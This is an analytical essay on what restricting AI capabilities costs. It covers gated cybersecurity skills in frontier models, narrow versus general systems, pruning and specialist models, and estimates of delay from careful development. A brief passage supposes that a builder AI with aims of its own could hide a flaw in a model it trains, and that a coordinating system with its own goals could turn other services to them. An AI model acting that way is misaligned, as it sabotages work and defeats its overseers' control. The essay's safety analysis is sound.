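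OpenAI may divide its models in a similar way. Anthropic's comparison table uses GPT-6 Cyber for OpenAI's cybersecurity score and GPT-6 Astra for its other scores. The table has no score for Astra on the same security test, so readers can't use it to estimate what ordinary OpenAI users lose. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, interrupted less than Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a test of difficult science and engineering work. Sol triggered no safety classifiers, while Fable 5 triggered them in 26% of attempts.

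### Leaving cybersecurity out of training

Anthropic restricted its Opus models earlier, during training. It tried to reduce the cybersecurity skills of Opus 4.7, released in April, while improving its other skills, according to a company statement quoted in Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. Bathgate could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own frontier models. Anthropic described this as an experiment and did not say in the statement how well the reduction worked or whether it harmed anything else.

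For the next two models Anthropic used a simpler method. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Their scores can be compared with those of Mythos 5, with the classifiers switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in open-source software | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80.0% |
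| Taking full control of the same software | 0 targets | 4 | 13 |
| Working attacks on Firefox | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 of 410 runs | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 24.4% solved | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. This result is useful to a developer who wants to help defenders more than attackers, since finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. It also suggests that the two skills are partly separable, though Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars might lead one to expect otherwise.

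Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets as Opus 4.8 and produced six times as many working attacks on Firefox. Anthropic attributes this to general improvements in ability. A model that gets better at reading code, planning and checking its work also gets better at hacking, even if no one trains it to hack.

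The UK's AI Security Institute found an even smaller difference in its simulated attacks on whole networks. Opus 5 completed one of these attacks in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. On a harder network, Opus 5 reached the furthest point of any model tested, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The networks had no active defenders and contained weaknesses that a model can exploit without inventing a new attack, which may be why Opus 5's weakness at building exploits mattered so little.

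A developer who applies the minimality principle by leaving a skill out of the last stage of training may only delay it. Opus 5's general training text presumably included plenty about computer security, so the restriction was much milder than domain removal. A developer who wanted to keep hacking ability low would probably also have to filter that text, or limit the general ability that now seems to produce the skill.

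### What Opus 5 gave up elsewhere

If avoiding cybersecurity training had badly harmed Opus 5's other abilities, one would expect it to do poorly at programming, the nearest neighbour. It did not:

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| FrontierCode (programming) | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| FrontierBench (science and engineering) | 43.3% | 33.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 70.6% | 66.1% |
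| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo rating) | 1720 | 1574 |

Opus 5 roughly tied with Fable 5 at programming and beat it at office work by 146 Elo points. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and by its usual formula a lead of that size means judges would prefer Opus 5's work about 70% of the time.

Fable 5's restriction explains part of its deficit on FrontierBench. Anthropic ran the test separately and got slightly different results, 44.4% for Opus 5 and 33.7% for Fable 5. Classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's model calls, spread over 26% of its attempts, compared with 5% of calls for Opus 5. If the interrupted attempts scored no better than Opus 4.8's average of 18.7%, Fable 5 must have scored about 39% on the rest, and it would have needed to solve about 60% of the interrupted tasks to match Opus 5. That is possible if the classifiers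 happened to flag the tasks Fable 5 was best at, but Opus 5 was probably the better model on this test even without the interruptions.

None of this shows how the training restriction affected Opus 5's performance. Measuring that would require comparing Opus 5 with a model trained in the same way but with cybersecurity tasks included, and Anthropic has not published results for such a model. It might have been better at programming, because hunting for exploitable bugs teaches a model how software fails, or worse, because the extra tasks would have taken up training time. Opus 5 scored 53.4% on FrontierCode. If the other model had scored 58%, that would mean the restriction lowered Opus 5's score by about 5 points, whereas a score of 50% would mean the restriction raised it by about 3.

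Fable 5 can't substitute for the twin. Anthropic released it six weeks earlier and charges twice as much for it, and the two models may differ in size, data and training methods. Any of these differences could hide a performance loss from the restrictions.

The same problem affects the hacking scores. Mythos 5 may be better than Opus 5 at building attacks because Anthropic trained it differently, or because it is a stronger model and extra strength matters most for building attacks. Their nearly equal programming scores favour the first explanation, but the programming tests may be too easy to show a difference between the models.

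Because its training restriction left Opus 5 weaker at building attacks, Anthropic gave it lighter safeguards and expected its cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5's users can look for flaws in their own source code, which Fable 5's users could not do until version 5.1. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 more capable at hacking and kept a wider safety margin for it than for Opus 5. Holding back a dangerous skill in training can therefore reduce what users lose to gating, and a full account of the restriction's effect on users would have to include that benefit.

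### What users pay for more ability

Prices give a rough idea of how much the lost performance is worth, which test scores don't measure. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $20 with Fable 5 and $10 with Opus 4.8. A customer who chooses Fable 5 for such a job presumably thinks the extra ability is worth at least $10.

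If 5% of these jobs fell back to Opus 4.8, customers would lose at least 50 cents' worth of ability per job on average. A biologist whose jobs all fell back would lose at least $10 per job. Customers would get some of that back if Anthropic charged the lower price for the jobs that Opus handled. The loss could still be far larger, since a company that saves a month of engineering with one job would be willing to pay much more than $20 for it.

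The price per token can also mislead, because a more able model may need fewer tokens. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's better performance lowers customers' cost per task. If Fable 5 finished a job with half as many tokens, customers would get the extra ability for nothing, and the price difference wouldn't measure the value of that ability.

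The premium did not last long. In July, Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result on the computer-use test at just over a third of the cost, and on one programming test it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's peak at half the cost per task. A customer who lost access to Fable 5's level of ability in June could buy something close to it for much less by late July, at least for office work and programming. Fable 5.2 now costs $8 and $40 per million tokens.

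Prices are least useful for measuring what users lose when the restricted abilities are the ones Anthropic guards most closely. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5 and vetted customers to decide who could use Mythos 5. A security firm might have paid ten times as much to have the classifiers removed, but Anthropic never sold that option, so prices don't reflect the firm's loss.

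## Can a narrow system match a general one at its own task?

Anthropic began with general models and held back a few of their skills. A developer could instead build a system that is good at one task and little else. If that system did its task as well as a general one, the minimality principle would not reduce performance on jobs that suit such a system. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, largely because they disagree about how much one skill depends on others.

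### The case for narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from a general agent. People value AI for particular jobs, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and no single job needs every ability. If no existing service could do a job, another service would develop one that could.

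He compares this to how people divide work. A chemical company employs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and sales staff. They learned their subjects separately and at the same time, which worked because little in one subject depends on the others. The company would gain little by merging their daily work into one job.

A narrow model should also waste fewer parameters. A model has a limited number of them, and those that store facts about opera don't help it design bridges. A specialist of the same size could use all its parameters for engineering, or a smaller specialist might do just as well. But the waste may be modest. Drexler describes a Google translation model that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single-pair model and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models.

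A narrow service can have broad knowledge. A good translation system needs knowledge of sport, technical subjects and people's motives to interpret a text, even though its only task is to translate. Keeping this knowledge means the service loses little performance, but also that it only partly meets the minimality principle. Its task gives it no reason to search for plans, but the model still contains everything it would need for a dangerous search.

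### The case for breadth

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) doubts that most work can be divided neatly among separate services, as in Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). He gives writing the post as an example. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

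People also use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, combining the services in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks without retraining. Ngo therefore thinks developers face a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified system.

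He does expect AI services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. So the two sides disagree less about today's tasks than about the hardest ones, which would probably include a pivotal act.

### Why some skills need broader practice

A small experiment shows how breadth can produce skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained simple networks on a puzzle like a row of 64 light switches. Each network has to determine whether an odd or even number of 16 particular switches are on, without being told which 16 matter.

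The puzzle is hard because any one of the 16 switches can always flip the answer, so a network that has found only 15 still does no better than guessing. There are also about 490 trillion possible sets of 16 switches.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this puzzle alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the full puzzle and four easier ones that each used only four of the sixteen switches. Of these, 27 learned the full puzzle, typically within 200 million examples. A fifth of those examples were of the full puzzle, so the successful networks typically needed at most 40 million examples of it.

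The easier puzzles helped because there are only about 635,000 possible sets of four switches. Once a network can solve the four easier puzzles, it only has to combine their answers. Networks with two internal layers learned faster than networks with one, and 27 two-layer networks succeeded, compared with 19 one-layer networks. This fits the idea that the first layer solves the easier puzzles and the second combines the results.

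If real skills build on each other like this, a model trained only on bridge designs might never learn to design a good bridge, no matter how many examples it saw. But Michaud and colleagues warn that their puzzle is contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

The experiment's "broad" training was also fairly narrow, because every easy puzzle was a part of the hard one. The result supports teaching geometry and the physics of materials to a model that designs bridges, but gives no reason to teach it unrelated subjects such as opera. Nobody has a list of the skills that bridge design builds on, which is a problem for a developer who wants a minimal system, and general planning could well be one of those skills.

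### Cutting a small model out of a large one

A developer could avoid such a list by training a general model first and then extracting the part that does the task. One method is to distil the large model into a small one. Another is to prune the large model by deleting parts of the network and, usually, retraining the rest.

Pruning away unwanted skills is difficult because different skills often share parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of switch puzzles, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family. Even when they deleted as many as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining often restored some of the second. How much the two skills overlapped varied between networks, depending on the random seed.

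Further training on the wanted puzzles separated the two skills more cleanly when it included a penalty that pushed the network to do without whole groups of connections. More neurons could then be deleted, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

The next test used pictures of handwritten digits, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones. Michaud and colleagues required 97% accuracy and compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed. Pruning a general network beat both distillation and training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

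Pruning also did best on a more realistic task, predicting Python code. A pruned version of a billion-parameter language model needed much less data to reach a given loss than a small model trained from scratch or distilled from a larger one. Deleting parts at random and then retraining worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed to matter least for Python and then retraining, so the model apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons.

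Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models on anything outside the narrow task. The results therefore show that a small model can keep a skill, but not that it lost the others, and a developer concerned with safety would need to know both.

These comparisons also start with a large model that someone else has already paid for. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, checked what happens when that model's training counts too. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They compared the result with models of the same shape that started from scratch and trained on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens. The scores are averages over eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning:

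| What the method removes | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels within layers (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Individual connections (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Pruning a large model easily beat training a small one from scratch when the comparison left out the 200 billion tokens used to train the large model. When it included them, training from scratch beat both Minitron methods but still lost to FLAP and Wanda. Wanda gave the best scores, but a model pruned that way runs no faster on ordinary hardware, so its user saves little.

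Counting tokens also makes the methods that remove layers or channels look more efficient than they are, because a bigger model uses more compute per token. By the usual rule that compute grows with parameters times tokens, training the large model and then pruning it took about 60% more compute than training the small one from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens. The benefit also shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more of the model, and it had almost disappeared at 81%.

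They were making small general models, but the same accounting applies to narrow ones. A company that already sells a large model can treat its training as money already spent, so pruning is cheaper. A project following the minimality principle can't ignore that training, because the large model may be what the project is trying not to build. It could prune a model weak enough to be safe, but that model might lack the skill the project needs.

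### Specialists at programming contests

In the LessWrong discussion *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence*, one commenter takes Drexler's model to predict poor returns to building general services compared with specialised ones. Programming contests are a convenient test of this prediction because the problems are hard, the scoring is objective and several teams have built specialised systems for them.

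An early comparison seemed to favour the general system. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialist system that OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed strategy. The system wrote 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit.

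The specialized system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. A later general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. It had no contest-specific strategy and wrote only about 1,000 solutions per problem. During training, it had learned some of the engineers' tricks on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

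But o3 also had much more training than o1, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth. The effect of specialising is easier to see within one model. On Codeforces, a programming contest website with chess-style ratings, o1 was rated 1673. Extra programming training raised that to 1807, and adding the full hand-designed strategy raised it to 2214. The specialist was far better than the general model it came from, but o3, the next general model, surpassed it with a rating of 2724.

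Hand-designed strategies remained useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reports using one to get a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems from gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model.

The best recent evidence comes from the chip company NVIDIA. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two of its Nemotron models. They trained them on solutions that other companies' general models had written, then compared them all on a single attempt at the IOI 2025 problems:

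| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | General | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC | Specialist, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC | Specialist, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| Ultra-CC | Specialist, taught by GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Nano-CC uses 3 billion parameters at a time and Ultra uses 55 billion, so on this task specialising made up for an 18-fold difference in size. This is the strongest support here for the idea that general models have a lot of unneeded capacity. But Ultra-CC, a version of Ultra with far less specialised training than Nano-CC, beat Nano-CC. Its lead grew from about 13 points out of 600 to 34 when the models could revise their solutions over five rounds.

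No specialist in the table matched its teacher. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, Nano-CC scored slightly higher than its teacher, with 71.6% against 69.5%. So a specialist can outperform the general model it learned from, but in these tests it usually didn't.

Nearly all of Nano's improvement also came from imitating the teacher. Training on the teacher's solutions raised its IOI score by 25 points, and reinforcement learning on contest problems then added less than 2. When Ficek and colleagues skipped the imitation and used only reinforcement learning, the score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9% after 30 steps. Without a strong general model to learn from, NVIDIA would probably have needed far more training.

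At the 2026 IOI, a version of Ultra-CC scored 535 points under the contestants' time and submission limits, ahead of the best human's 498. It was an unofficial entry and ran on up to 760 high-end chips. This result compares a specialist with people, so it doesn't show whether a general model would have done better.

Nano-CC and Ultra-CC are general models with extra training in programming. Nobody tried to remove their other knowledge, so they aren't narrow in the sense the minimality principle requires. Their scores therefore probably overstate how well a narrow system of the same size could perform.

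### Specialists in biology

Biology has a longer tradition of truly narrow models. Protein language models, for example, learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. General models have now beaten some of them.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use the virus to deliver gene therapies, and the test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Although Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos 5 for this task, the model outperformed sophisticated protein language models by reasoning about the biology.

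The result supports the view that breadth produces skill, but shell assembly is the simplest trait of this virus to predict, so specialists might still lead on harder ones. Mythos 5 is also probably much larger than the protein models, and its size may have mattered more than its breadth. Specialists benefit from scale too. While developing its protein model GPT-4b micro, OpenAI found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably.

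In practice, general models often use specialised tools rather than replace them. In Anthropic's drug-design tests, Mythos 5 chose where on a target protein a drug should attach, ran specialised design tools and recovered when they failed. It matched or beat skilled human operators and produced strong candidates for 9 of the 14 targets. OpenAI's general GPT-6 models designed new proteins in November 2026 with help from specialised models.

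This division of labour looks a lot like Drexler's. The large exception is that a general system decides what to do with the narrow tools.

### One general ability or many

Test scores can also help answer the question, by indicating whether one underlying ability drives a model's performance on every task. If it does, a developer can't make the model much better at designing bridges without also making it better at hacking. If models have many separate abilities, a developer could improve one without changing the others.

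AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which may reflect a single ability. Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and computer use. These figures probably exaggerate the link because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

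Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a statistical method to look for a few underlying scores that could account for models' results on many tests. One score, which gave similar weight to every kind of test, explained about half the variation between models. A second, much weaker score was high for models that are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

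The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies by other researchers that found one, two and three underlying abilities. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to tests that cover too few kinds of task.

Even a firm answer would not settle whether narrowing a system reduces its performance. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

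The scores can't show whether a system needs general ability to do well at one task, because developers tried to make nearly all the models in these comparisons good at everything. A comparison of decathletes would have the same problem. The best-funded decathletes probably run faster and throw further than the others, so their sprint and javelin results would rise together, even though a sprinter doesn't have to practise the javelin.

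Epoch AI takes the second score as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Opus 5's hacking scores could fit either world. They rose without any training on hacking tasks, but stayed well behind Mythos 5's at building attacks.

Michaud and colleagues end with much the same uncertainty. If a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want into a strong narrow system. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system may never be as strong as a general one.

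### When a general system builds the narrow one

General models can also make narrow ones more efficient. Anthropic had Mythos 5 work on a genomics problem for more than a week, with only high-level guidance from people. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. That model outperformed one 100 times larger that had recently been published in *Science*.

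Judged only by the finished product, this restriction improves performance. A biologist gets better results from a far smaller model, which presumably can't write an email or plan a cyberattack. Other companies' models may be able to do similar work. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools when testers switched off its biology filters.

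But to build the genomics model, Mythos 5 had to find suitable data, choose a design, write the training code and evaluate the result. Little of that work is specific to cells, and much the same work could produce a model that predicts which changes make a virus more dangerous. The viral-shell result was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for Fable 5's broad biology safeguards. The small model can be narrow because a general system did the work of building it, so the dangerous ability is now in the general system.

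The minimality principle also applies to the thinking that goes into building tools, and Yudkowsky regards AI design as especially dangerous. Using a general AI to build a hundred harmless specialized ones might therefore require more dangerous thinking than using one moderately capable system throughout.

Confining the general ability to a builder, a system that trains the small model, still has advantages. A developer could run the builder for a week in a closed environment, test the small model and then shut the builder down, instead of exposing a general system to every user's requests. People may also find a narrow model easier to understand and check. However, if the builder had aims of its own, it could act on them during that week, perhaps by hiding a flaw in the model it was training.

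Drexler would also divide the builder into narrower services, which he expects to handle the many smaller tasks that make up AI research, such as recommending a network design or selecting an algorithm. But he concedes that these services would make a general agent easier to build, and that someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it.

Something would also have to coordinate all these services. Ngo thinks a system able to combine them for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to follow a complex plan for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler would presumably build the coordinator from bounded services too, so the disagreement would be about how much performance that would lose. Nobody has measured this for a task anywhere near as hard as a pivotal act.

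People could also build and coordinate the specialists themselves, as OpenAI's engineers did when they designed the strategy for o1-ioi. That would avoid the need for a general system to do this work, but the project would move only as fast as its engineers.

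## How much development time and engineering does restriction add?

When people do work that a restricted AI isn't allowed to do, the project slows to their speed, so restriction may affect development time more than test scores. Nobody has timed two otherwise identical AI projects, one restricted and one not, so the available estimates rest on argument and on comparisons with other kinds of engineering.

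### Yudkowsky's 50% estimate

In 2017 Yudkowsky put a proposition to other researchers about two projects with the same ideas for building AGI and similar computing power. One project hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, where success means an aligned advanced AI. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on its power. The proposition is that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer than the careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes T years:

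minimum extra time = the smaller of 0.5 × T and 2 years

The claim is that a careful project takes at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one takes at least three. The two-year minimum applies when the careless project takes more than four years, so the claim is proportionally weaker for long projects. If the careless project takes ten years, the careful one takes at least twelve, which is only 20% longer.

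Even so, *AGI Ruin* imagines a lead of only two years, so with a two-year delay, rivals could build a dangerous AI just as the careful project finished.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that a team that doesn't fully understand its AI can't tell which part will fail, so to be careful it has to overbuild everything. The Space Shuttle's engineers could not have strengthened only the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*, because they didn't know in advance that those would be the problem. He adds that people are bad at predicting delays. In one experiment, students gave much the same forecast for a project whether they were asked for the best case or the average case, and the actual result was usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecast.

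These are good reasons to expect some delay, but they don't favour 50% over 20% or 200%. The proposition also covers alignment as a whole, not just restriction.

### The share that comes from restriction

Yudkowsky lists about ten likely sources of delay. Most would delay an aligned AI of any ability. For example, the team might build a second AI to inspect the first, test more, and avoid renting Amazon's servers because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code. Four of the delays come from restriction itself.

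The careful team lets the AI optimise only small parts of itself that are safe even if people don't fully understand them. The team's programmers then have to build by hand the abilities that a careless project gets when its AI improves itself. This could be the largest of the four costs, because OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a lot of compute to keep coding agents, and those are far less powerful than an AI that can redesign itself.

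The team also can't use an enormous neural network for any component it has to trust, because nobody could see how the network reached its answers. The team needs something more transparent, which may take much longer to build. Whenever someone proposes a new optimisation method, the team has to rework it so the AI still pursues only limited tasks, then check the result for dangers.

The fourth source of delay is human approval of every major step. If the AI takes 10 minutes to complete a step and a person takes 50 minutes to approve it, each step takes an hour, six times as long as it would without approval. A chip twice as fast would save only five minutes, and hiring more reviewers would help only if the AI could work on several independent steps at once.

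A developer who adds a restriction late may also have to rebuild the system. In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a July 2017 list, Nate Soares of MIRI imagines a company that could have a self-improving AI within a year and then discovers problems that force a redesign. If the company forbids thoughts about deceiving people, for instance, the AI may lose the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions. If the company blocks thoughts about geopolitics, the AI may stop thinking altogether, because some obscure part of it was using questions about geopolitics to manage its own resources.

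In another of Soares's cases, the AI could repair its own faults, but only if the company let it modify itself faster than people could review the changes. Or the company might realise that its planned pivotal act requires detailed models of human minds. The company would then have to choose a different act and redesign much of the system for it.

Soares expects some of these problems to take many months to fix, but the list contains no measurements. Soares calls the list narrow and worries that readers will mistake it for a representative sample. The list implies that a restriction takes less work if the developer plans for it from the start. Roland and colleagues did this when they trained a model with removable modules, although they were separating fields of knowledge, which is probably easier than separating kinds of reasoning.

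Restriction can also save time. A developer who needs only a moderately capable system can stop improving it sooner and has fewer abilities to align. Yudkowsky's comparison includes some of this saving, because the careless project has to reach unlimited superintelligence.

### What safety adds in other engineering

Yudkowsky supports the 50% figure with examples from fields where failure has serious consequences. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, kept their code smaller than that of large Linux projects and probably spent well over 50% more time approving each function. Making hospital equipment safe probably adds over 50% to its cost, even without the bureaucracy. Yudkowsky offers these examples as seemingly obvious, but all except the NASA figure are guesses.

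Measured figures for similar work come from COCOMO II, a widely used model for estimating the cost of software, which multiplies estimated effort by a factor for how much harm a failure would do. In the manual from the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000), the factor is 0.82 if a failure would be a slight inconvenience, 1 for ordinary software and 1.26 if it would risk human life. Software for a heart monitor would therefore take about 26% more effort than ordinary software, and about 54% more than a similar program whose failure would be only a slight inconvenience.

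Aviation figures vary more. The DO-178B standard applies its strictest level, A, to software whose failure would be catastrophic, and level D to software whose failure would be minor. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) reproduces industry figures of 3 to 12 lines of code a day at level A and 25 to 64 at level D. Level A therefore takes about eight times as much effort per line at the slow ends of these ranges and about five times as much at the fast ends. But in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, the consultant Vance Hilderman (2014) estimates that DO-178B raised software certification costs by only 20–40%.

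The two figures have different baselines. Koopman's figure compares the most and least critical software covered by the standard, and the most critical software may also be harder to write. Hilderman's is an average increase, and some of the companies included in it may have worked carefully before the standard required them to. The report Koopman quotes also contains cost models with lower estimates.

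The most detailed accounts concern seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Its developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. According to Klein et al. (2014), the kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and 20.5 to prove correct, including 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse. Under a standard estimation model, an ordinary kernel of this size takes 4 person-years, so the first proved kernel took nearly six times as much effort. Klein et al. expect that a team repeating the work on a new kernel would need 8 person-years, twice the ordinary estimate.

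Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, compares seL4 with Pistachio, a similar kernel with no proof. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), he estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, excluding the reusable tools.

All these ratios measure effort or money, whereas Yudkowsky's proposition is about time. A larger project can hire more people, so in COCOMO II calendar time grows only with roughly the cube root of effort. On that rule, the figures become:

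| Comparison | Source | Effort ratio | Extra calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standard against no standard | Hilderman | 1.2–1.4 | 6–12% |
| Risk to life against slight inconvenience | USC Center for Software Engineering | 1.5 | 15% |
| Proved kernel against ordinary one, second attempt | Klein et al. | 2 | 26% |
| Proved kernel against Pistachio | Heiser | 2–3 | 26–44% |
| Proved kernel against ordinary one, first attempt | Klein et al. | 5.7 | 78% |
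| Level A against level D | Koopman | 5–8 | 70–100% |

A project would need about 3.4 times the effort to take 50% longer. The increase in effort exceeds that for a first attempt at a formally verified kernel, and for the strictest aviation software compared with the least strict, but not in the other comparisons. The first careful AGI project would be a first attempt, so those figures offer Yudkowsky some support.

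The cube-root rule may also be too optimistic. One aerospace company used COCOMO II to plan the flight-control software for an aircraft and expected to finish in 30.6 months, but the project took 54. Effort exceeded the plan by only 42%, while time exceeded it by 76%. The code had grown from an expected 140,000 lines to 170,000, and managers had set a tight schedule, but neither seems enough to explain the whole delay.

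### Which lessons carry over to AI

These ratios measure the effort of making software reliable, not of making it less capable. They also depend on a precise description of what the software should do. Klein et al. could prove that seL4's code matched its specification because the specification was mathematical. Nobody can yet write such a specification for "search for plans only within engineering", and a neural network has no readable lines of code to check against it.

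The size of the system probably affects both development time and engineering effort. Under their minimality rule, seL4's designers keep out of the kernel any function that could run outside it. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size, so halving the specification cuts the work to about a quarter. Small components are also quicker to write. A second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775.

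If AI systems behave similarly, a narrow one could be much easier to check than a general one. But someone still has to supply whatever the designers left out. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers of its own, and for more than a decade few people had the expertise to build good systems on it. A restricted AI could likewise leave engineers to break up problems that a general system would handle whole.

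Changing a verified system also takes time. Small optimisations to seL4 that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One large set of new features took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. An AI company that retrained its model every few months might have to repeat much of its safety work each time, so the total delay would be longer than the delay to the first version.

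### Work that more people cannot speed up

Hiring more people shortens a project only if they can divide the work. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary alignment problem that takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that one person can finish in five years, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before.

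The whole job takes 25 years whether there are 184 researchers or 10,000. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If a discovery brings AGI forward by two years, they fail, even if the same discovery eliminates the need for all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

The numbers are invented, and Soares says real research is more complicated. He expects that the work of observing how existing AI systems behave can be divided fairly well among many people, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may be harder to divide. In the worst case, the field might need a new generation of researchers who grew up with better ideas.

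Restricting an AI involves some work that can be divided among teams and some that must be done in sequence. A company that wanted to filter ten hazardous subjects out of its training text could give each subject to a different team. Defining what it means for an AI to think within a single domain, precisely enough to build one, looks much more like work that takes many years of sequential research. If a restriction fails only after training, the team must redesign it, retrain the model and test it again, in that order.

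Soares's figure of 25 years is based on people doing the research. An AI that did this research faster would shorten that time, but it would have to reason about AI design, which Yudkowsky considers one of the most dangerous subjects for it to think about. The restriction might therefore rule out the best way to make up the lost time.

### What alignment added at OpenAI

Leike's figures come from OpenAI's own experience and are much lower than Yudkowsky's. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The work on GPT-3 took about nine months, which OpenAI later cut to about three by reusing code and data.

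Much of that process had to be done in order. The team collected examples of good answers, trained the model on them, asked people to compare its new answers, and used the comparisons for further training. Reuse made these steps faster but didn't let the team do them in parallel. A nine-month delay would add 50% to an 18-month project, while a three-month delay would add that much only to a six-month project.

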